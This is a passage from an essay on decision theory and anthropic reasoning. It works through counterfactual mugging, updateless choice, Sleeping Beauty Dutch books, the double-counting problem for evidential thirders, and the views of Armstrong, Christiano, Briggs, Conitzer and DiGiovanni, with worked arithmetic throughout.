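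Smaller stakes make the idea more appealing. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a prize company coming to your house while you are out, with two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. The reader asked whether Bob gets his $100 back. Most who replied thought so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you have a continuing relationship with Bob and want him to do such things again, and that nobody had said Bob would have handed over the winnings only if you were the sort of person to repay him.

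In a symmetrical version of the mugging, you no longer seem to lose money on one side of the coin in order to gain it on the other. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks you for $100 and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 ahead, while people who refuse get nothing. But you might pay without caring about any excluded world. If you expect to choose the same way in both cases, paying now is evidence that you would have paid in the other case, and so that Omega will give you the $10,000. One fix is for Omega to ask for $200 on tails, so that the two choices are no longer identical and you can't simply assume that they match.

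### Which prior?

An updateless reasoner follows the policy that is best according to their prior, so they have to keep an original measure, and choosing a different one can change the answer. Someone who updates doesn't have this problem, because they can act on their current credences, whatever they believed earlier.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the probability of 1/2 comes from, since you first hear about the coin when Omega tells you how it landed. The exact figure doesn't matter much here, because paying is better whenever *q*, the original weight on heads, is above 1/101 (own arithmetic). But suppose Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin, with odd digits in place of tails. If your original measure includes the fact that the digit is odd, then *q*, now the weight on even digits, is 0 and you have no reason to pay. You can be updateless about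 the digit only if you start from a state in which you hadn't worked it out.

Readers of Nesov's post also invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet one or the other, and the probability of meeting No-mega is *p*, then paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better if *p* is below about 0.33 (own arithmetic).

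One reader answered that Omega certainly exists once it is standing in front of you, while No-mega is still very unlikely. Another objected that this is just updating, and asked why you may update on Omega's appearance but not on the coin. A better reply was that a hypothetical being who rewards those who would pay seems about as likely as No-mega, so their effects roughly cancel. This reply uses only the prior, but it relies on guesses about the relative weights of beings nobody expects to meet.

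Many people justify paying by saying that they would have committed to it before the toss. That reason doesn't apply if you were never uncertain about the toss. Suppose it took place long before you were born, and the other result would have led Omega to make the sky green. You have seen a blue sky all your life, so there was never a time when you were uncertain and would have wanted to commit.

Those who would still pay argue that the reasoning "I exist under a blue sky, so paying can't help" is unreliable. If the coin had landed the other way, you might never have existed, but Omega could still have worked out what you would do under a blue sky and acted on it. The possible person whose decision Omega worked out would have reasoned as you do, and wrongly concluded that the decision made no difference. This argument needs a prior from before you were born, in which even your existence is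 uncertain. That prior is hard to specify, and it may give no weight to possibilities you have never thought of, such as the copy in Room 3.

### Judging acts or judging policies

MacAskill suspects the two sides are answering different questions. Moral philosophers distinguish a *criterion of rightness* (what makes an act right) from a *decision procedure* (a method for choosing acts). In chess, checkmate wins the game, but "give checkmate" isn't useful advice on the first move. MacAskill treats causal and evidential decision theory as criteria for acts, and thinks functional decision theory mostly describes a good procedure to have. He proposes applying causal decision theory to acts and dispositions separately. You could then say that refusing Omega is the right act, and also that it would have been better to be someone who pays.

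*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) also denies that you can measure an act's rationality by how well people who behave that way tend to do. It holds that two-boxers are rational when the boxes are transparent, even though one-boxers usually leave with more money.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) accepts much of this division but keeps the updateless advice. It treats paying as something like cooperation with your past self, separate from how decision theory evaluates acts. This works well for Nesov's coin but less well for the blue sky, because no past self wanted the deal. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* addresses a similar problem in ethics, the question "What if everybody did that?", by still evaluating acts but changing the decision theory used to choose them. If that is possible, you can take policies seriously while still evaluating acts.

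There is also an argument against separating the two questions. Someone is a single agent partly because their decisions serve shared purposes, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. In the symmetrical mugging with payments of $100 and $200, the person who sees heads can save $100 by refusing, and the person who sees tails can save $200. If both refuse, each loses the $10,000 that the other's willingness to pay would have brought. Both would do better if both paid, whichever of them is real.

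In the original mugging, only the person who sees heads gains from the policy of paying. The person who sees tails loses $100, and has a reason to pay only if they share a purpose with the person who would have seen heads, such as doing well on average across both outcomes. Someone who wants money only in the actual world doesn't have that purpose, and can refuse without making a mistake about the coin.

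## Does updating count the same evidence twice when copies decide together?

A thirder gives more weight to worlds with more copies. An evidential reasoner treats their own choice as a sign of what every copy will choose, so they evaluate it by the combined results of all the copies' choices. Someone who does both uses the number of copies twice, once in forming beliefs and again in adding up results.

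The predictor that is right 75% of the time, and simulates you only on tails, shows what this costs. An evidential thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3. On heads, one-boxing loses k, because Omega has filled the box at random. On tails, the simulation and the real you both one-box, which gains M − k. The expected gain is

(1/3)(−k) + (2/3)(M − k) = 2M/3 − k,

so an evidential thirder one-boxes when M/k is above 1.5. An evidential halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and gets M/2 − k, which is also the ex ante gain. The table includes the causal thresholds from before, and takes k to be $1,000 in the last two columns (own arithmetic).

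| Pairing | Expected gain from one-boxing | One-boxes when M/k is above | Gain if M = $1,800 | Gain if M = $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | (M − 2k)/3 | 2 | −$67 | $167 |
| CDT with halfing | (M − 3k)/4 | 3 | −$300 | −$125 |
| EDT with thirding | 2M/3 − k | 1.5 | $200 | $667 |
| EDT with halfing | M/2 − k | 2 | −$100 | $250 |
| Ex ante | M/2 − k | 2 | −$100 | $250 |

At $1,800, the evidential thirder expects to gain $200 by one-boxing. But under the prior, one-boxing is worth $1,350 and two-boxing is worth $1,450, so one-boxing costs the thirder $100 on average.

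Suppose a world has prior weight w and N copies, and each copy's choice adds g on average. A policy gains wNg there. A causal thirder multiplies a weight of wN by g, and an evidential halfer multiplies a weight of w by Ng. These two pairings work because both give wNg. A causal halfer gets wg, which leaves out N, and an evidential thirder gets wN²g, which counts N twice (own derivation, before rescaling).

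Adding copies whose choices have no effect makes the errors worse. Suppose that on tails Omega runs nine simulations but looks at the choice of only one. The ex ante threshold for M/k stays at 2, as do the thresholds of the causal thirder and the evidential halfer. But the evidential thirder now one-boxes whenever M/k is above 1.1, and the causal halfer only when it is above 11 (own arithmetic).

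### Ten people and no copies

The same conflict can arise among ordinary people. In a puzzle by the forum user Psy-Kosh, ten people who care about saving children in Africa go into separate rooms. The organiser tosses a coin. On heads, one person chosen at random becomes a "decider", and on tails nine do. The organiser tells each person whether they are a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then answers "yea" or "nay", and the answers determine a donation to charity. If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

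| | Heads | Tails | Expected donation beforehand | Expected donation once you know you are a decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay". But suppose you learn that you are a decider. Your chance of being one was 1/10 if the coin landed heads and 9/10 if it landed tails, so you should now be 90% confident of tails. "Yea" then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, and every decider can reason the same way.

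Telling the deciders to stay at 50% would be the wrong fix. Nobody in the puzzle has a duplicate or loses a memory, and the update is ordinary conditionalization on something that might not have happened. If a decider could make a private bet on the coin and keep the winnings, she should bet on tails at odds of up to 9 to 1. In 1,000 rounds there would be about 5,000 deciders, and about 4,500 of them would win by betting on tails.

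If everyone says "yea" in those 1,000 rounds, the average donation per decider is indeed $910. But this is the wrong average to use, because it counts each tails round nine times, while the charity receives one donation per round, however many people decided on it. The charity gets $550,000 in total instead of $700,000 (own arithmetic).

One remedy is for each decider to claim only a share of the credit. If nine people split the credit on tails, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to a decider and "nay" is worth $140, so "nay" is better by the same ratio as beforehand. The comparison is the same if the organiser picks one decider at random and acts only on that person's answer. The decider still believes in tails at 90%, but her answer is one-ninth as likely to matter on tails as on heads (own arithmetic).

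A causal reasoner holds the other deciders' answers fixed. If you expect them to say "nay", saying "yea" would cut the $700 donation to nothing on tails and to $100 on heads, so you say "nay". If you expect them to say "yea", then "yea" gives an expected donation of $910 and "nay" only $70, because the charity gets nothing on tails if you disagree with the others (own arithmetic). Causal reasoning therefore allows the best plan but doesn't lead everyone to it.

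Counting the deciders twice would be right if the benefit also grew with their number. If each person cares about the donation only when they are a decider, then beforehand "yea" is worth $455 to each person and "nay" $350 (own arithmetic), and all ten would agree on "yea". So whether the $910 calculation is a mistake depends on what the deciders want.

### Christiano's calculator bet

Paul Christiano gives an example that doesn't use the thirder's assumption. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) treats this example as one of the main objections to combining evidential reasoning with updating. In the example, you give a mathematical statement X a probability of 50%, and a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time tells you that X is true. At what odds should you bet on X?

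The obvious answer is up to 99 to 1. But suppose you live in a universe large enough to contain N copies of you, all with calculators of their own, and you care about their total winnings. Someone offers a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. You update to 99% and then work out what accepting would mean:

- If X is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and accept, and together they win $0.99N.
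- If X is false, 0.01N copies see "true" and accept, and together they lose $10N.

The expected total is 0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N, or about $0.88N, so you accept. Under the prior, the same policy has an expected loss of about $4.50N. By the first calculation, you would accept bets at up to 9,801 to 1, which is 99 squared (own arithmetic).

Christiano thinks the calculator's answer is counted twice, first in your confidence in X and again in the number of copies who share your evidence. He thinks an evidential reasoner can't give up the count of copies, because it follows from caring about everyone whose choice is correlated with yours, so he gives up the update instead. You evaluate each act using the prior, and summing over the copies already gives odds of 99 to 1. On this view, "99% confident" describes the odds at which you end up betting, and you don't need it to calculate them.

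One reader thought you should take the bet after all, since many more copies see "true" if X is true. Another pointed out that this leaves out the copies whose calculators showed "false", who are in the same position. If they can bet on "false" at the same odds and every copy follows this reasoning, 99% of the copies win $1 and the other 1% lose $1,000, whether or not X is true. Together they lose $9.01N (own arithmetic).

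Programs could learn the same mistake by trial and error. A reader imagined identical learning programs that each get a reward equal to the whole group's winnings. In each round, either the programs that saw "true" or those that saw "false" get the offer to bet, with equal probability. When the programs offered the bet are right, many of them learn that betting pays, but when they are wrong, only a few learn from the huge losses. The programs end up betting, even though the group loses money on average.

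### Two sets of bets against Beauty

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that you would accept one at a time but that together lose you money whatever happens. Philosophers use such bets to test whether beliefs are rational. In Sleeping Beauty, a fair test can't depend on anything hidden from her. If the bookmaker made an offer only on Monday and she knew this, she could infer the day from the offer. In Hitchcock's version, the bookmaker sleeps and wakes when she does and offers the same bet at every waking.

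*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) goes through Briggs's version of Hitchcock's bets. Briggs also devised a second set of bets. The amounts below come from setting the small bonus in Briggs's formulas to $1.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$13 | $16 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each waking | $11 | −$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | $17 | −$14 |
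| Briggs's bet at each waking | −$19 | $6 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, so either Sunday bet looks worth $1.50. When she wakes, how much each waking bet seems worth to her depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory. The next table shows these values (own arithmetic).

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −$2.33 | −$2.33 |
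| CDT with halfing | $1.00 | −$6.50 |
| EDT with thirding | −$8.33 | $1.67 |
| EDT with halfing | −$3.50 | −$3.50 |

Hitchcock's bets guarantee a loss only for the causal halfer, who counts one loss of $9 on tails although she will lose it twice. Only the evidential thirder is sure to lose on Briggs's bets, because she doubles the $6 after already doubling the weight of tails. Briggs concludes that causal reasoners should be thirders and evidential reasoners halfers. Both then bet at the same odds, and Briggs proves that neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book, provided that they always choose alike at wakings they can't tell apart and that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin.

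*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares the causal halfer's trouble to a prisoner's dilemma with a clone. Two causal reasoners each open a box and can expect to lose $10, while two evidential reasoners leave theirs closed. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, which defends halfing, argues that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Beauty's problem. Rejecting causal decision theory protects the halfer's beliefs from Hitchcock's bets, but a thirder can equally protect hers from Briggs's bets by rejecting evidential decision theory.

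Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that thirding satisfies the standard principles of rationality if the problem is represented correctly, and that this explains why diachronic Dutch books (those with bets at different times) don't work against it. This claim may need qualifying, because Briggs's bets do work against a thirder who treats her choice as evidence of what she does on the other day.

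Lewis's kind of halfer is open to a sure loss under either decision theory. Draper and Pust point out that if Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she hears that it is Monday, a bookmaker can exploit the change. On Sunday she would sell a ticket paying $1 on heads for 50 cents, and on Monday she would buy it back for 66 cents (own arithmetic). Because she knows the day and buys only once, it makes no difference whether she considers what her other self will do. Meacham's halfer, who stays at 1/2, avoids this loss.

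### When the copies see different things

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that being a halfer isn't enough for an evidential reasoner to avoid double counting, although Briggs's pairing suggests it is. In Conitzer's variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's, black if Monday's was white and white if it was black.

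Suppose she wakes in a white room. She could see white in three equally likely worlds: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Only one includes a grey room, so her credence in grey falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Waking in a black room has the same effect. Thirders and halfers agree about this, because every world contains two wakings.

You can now reuse Briggs's bets, with "grey" in place of "heads". The bookmaker offers the waking bet only in white or black rooms, so Beauty gets one offer if there is a grey room and two if there isn't. An evidential Beauty who sees white expects to make the same choice if she sees black, since the colours are interchangeable. She values the bet at (1/3)(−$19) + (2/3)(2 × $6) = $1.67 and accepts it. Together with the Sunday bet, she loses $2 whatever happens (own arithmetic). It is enough for her to be 99% confident that she would choose the same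 way in both rooms.

An evidential reasoner could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. She would then value the waking bet at −$2.33 and refuse it, as a causal reasoner would. But it is hard to believe that a difference in wall colour stops one choice from being evidence about the other when the same person makes both for the same reasons. If each choice is still evidence about the other, Conitzer's case is a serious problem for the claim that halfing suits evidential reasoning, because the extra weight on worlds with two offers comes from updating on the colour of the room, which halfers also do.

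### Who gets the winnings

All these betting arguments add together Beauty's wins and losses from different days. That makes sense if one person keeps all the money, but two copies in separate rooms may not care about each other's money. Armstrong therefore argues that we can't use Dutch books to choose between thirding and halfing until we specify how much the copies care about one another.

In his test case, every copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and the copies know that they will all choose alike. He calculates the most they should pay from the ordinary probability of 1/2 for each side of the coin, without using any credence about which copy one is.

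If the copies want to maximize their total welfare, buying at price x gains 2(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads. The expected gain is 1 − 3x/2, so they should pay up to £2/3. If they want to maximize their average welfare, the gain on tails is only 1 − x, so the expected gain is 1/2 − x and they should pay up to £1/2. These prices match a thirder's and a halfer's credences in tails, respectively.

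Selfish copies are harder, because it's unclear whom a selfish person cares about in a world where they don't exist. Armstrong imagines two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are alike except for their labels. A coin flip creates one of them at random on heads and both on tails. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about Beauty. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty does the same if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads she cares about whichever of the two exists, since that person would have the same mind.

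| What the copy cares about | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of the copies, or a shared cause | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| Average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

The choice of reference class, which made the halfer's credence depend on irrelevant onlookers, corresponds here to a choice about whose welfare the copies value. If they care about the average welfare of a population that also includes *n* onlookers, their highest price is £(2n + 2)/(3n + 4). The same fraction is the credence in tails of a halfer whose reference class includes those onlookers (own arithmetic). The dependence on onlookers seems less mysterious here, because anyone who cares about average welfare has to specify which population to average over.

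Armstrong derives these results from three principles. The first is that you can commit yourself to a future decision, unless your future self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. The second is that how a problem came about doesn't matter if the choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. The third is that two problems call for the same decision if they offer the same possible joint choices with the same value for each person. He needs the third principle only for selfish copies, and admits that a causal reasoner could object to it because referring to joint choices seems to assume evidential reasoning, so the selfish rows of the table are less secure than the others.

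*Anthropic decision theory* extends this to people who aren't identical. Armstrong calls a restriction on two people's joint choices a *self-confirming linking* if believing it would lead both to make choices that make it true. "We will choose alike" is an example for twins in a prisoner's dilemma, because each then compares only the outcomes where both cooperate or both defect. "We will choose differently" doesn't qualify, because identical people who believed it would still choose alike. Someone who follows the theory adopts such a linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximizes expected value using the ordinary probabilities. If the people differ, they may also have to bargain over how to divide the gains, and the theory doesn't specify how.

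These results weaken the inference from bets to beliefs. A price of £2/3 could come from a causal thirder, an evidential halfer, or someone who has no credence about their location but cares about the copies' total welfare. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such problems, which goes further than the argument requires. In Psy-Kosh's puzzle, a decider can validly assign tails a probability of 90% and still need to take care when using it for a joint decision.

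### DiGiovanni's defence

DiGiovanni accepts the arithmetic of double counting but denies that it discredits either thirding or evidential reasoning. Part of the defence is that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking Briggs's Sunday bet and refusing the waking bet, so she won't lose. If she can't, she wakes up thinking that tails is likely and knowing that her other self chooses as she does. The waking bet then looks good, and it is too late to undo the Sunday bet.

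The defence deals with the certainty of the loss, which is less important than it looks. On Sunday, Briggs's waking bet has an expected value of −$3.50, and the Sunday bet has one of $1.50. Adding the Sunday bet only spreads the loss so that Beauty loses $2 however the coin lands. She should still be willing to pay up to $3.50 on Sunday to stop herself from taking the waking bet (own arithmetic), and the defence doesn't remove this conflict between her preference on Sunday and her choice on waking.

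DiGiovanni answers that someone who is no longer choosing from Sunday's perspective has no reason to decide as if they were, and compares this with refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging. The comparison seems weak because you know how the coin landed by the time Omega asks for $100, so you can say that the other world doesn't exist. Beauty doesn't know which world is actual, and she learned nothing on waking that she hadn't foreseen on Sunday.

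Another part of the defence is that people who don't update in the thirder's way can also act against their earlier interests. Besides Conitzer's case, DiGiovanni describes one with ten people in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Anyone in a red jacket may take a bet that wins $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails.

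Suppose you find that you are wearing a red jacket and you follow Meacham's rule, which leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 because someone wears a red jacket either way. If you care about the other nine people and are sure that they will choose as you do, you count ten losses on tails and refuse unless C is above 9, which is the right threshold by the prior. But if you care only about yourself, or think the others might choose differently, you count fewer losses and accept too easily. With C at $4, a selfish person expects to gain $2 by accepting, although a policy of accepting would lose each person 25 cents on average (own arithmetic).

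This is a good argument against the idea that an evidential reasoner can stop updating. The calculation has to account for the number of people in red jackets, and if your choice isn't evidence about theirs, it has to do so through your beliefs. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who uses the prior to choose a whole policy. A selfish person who does this gives a weight of 1/20 to heads with a red jacket and 1/2 to tails with a red jacket, and refuses the bet unless C is above 9.

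DiGiovanni also points out that the objection depends heavily on assumptions about values. A selfish evidential thirder, who doesn't care about her other waking, counts only one gain of $6, values Briggs's waking bet at −$2.33, and refuses it. If losing bets showed that beliefs were wrong, thirding would be wrong for altruists and right for egoists. Someone unsure whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory would have to adjust their credence in heads to match. I find it hard to think of another subject where beliefs about what happened should depend on one's ethics. This seems to me the best part of the defence, and a strong objection to reading Briggs's pairing as advice about what to believe.

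<!-- -->

The defence also needs an argument for thirding, or for a halfer's rule with a wide reference class. As in the earlier arguments about selection, the choice between them depends on whether you were more likely to exist in a world with more observers. DiGiovanni's derivation also assumes that you are equally likely to be any of the observers in a world. A commenter objected that DiGiovanni gives no reason for this assumption. DiGiovanni calls it plausible but doesn't claim to have proved it, so the derivation mainly shows what the disagreement is about.

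The same commenter compared double counting to mixing purple paint. Some people say the red goes in before the blue, and others say after. Either order works, but someone persuaded by both camps who adds red twice won't get purple. DiGiovanni replied that the analogy assumes the aim is to do best by the prior, and that thirding is about what to believe while evidential decision theory is about how to choose. The reply is fair as far as belief is concerned. The analogy doesn't show whether to give up thirding or evidential decision theory, and someone with a different aim could keep both.

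In Psy-Kosh's puzzle, though, all ten people want the charity to get as much as possible. By DiGiovanni's reasoning, if they had no chance to agree on a plan, each decider should say "yea", even though they can all work out that groups who reason this way earn the charity $150 less per round on average.
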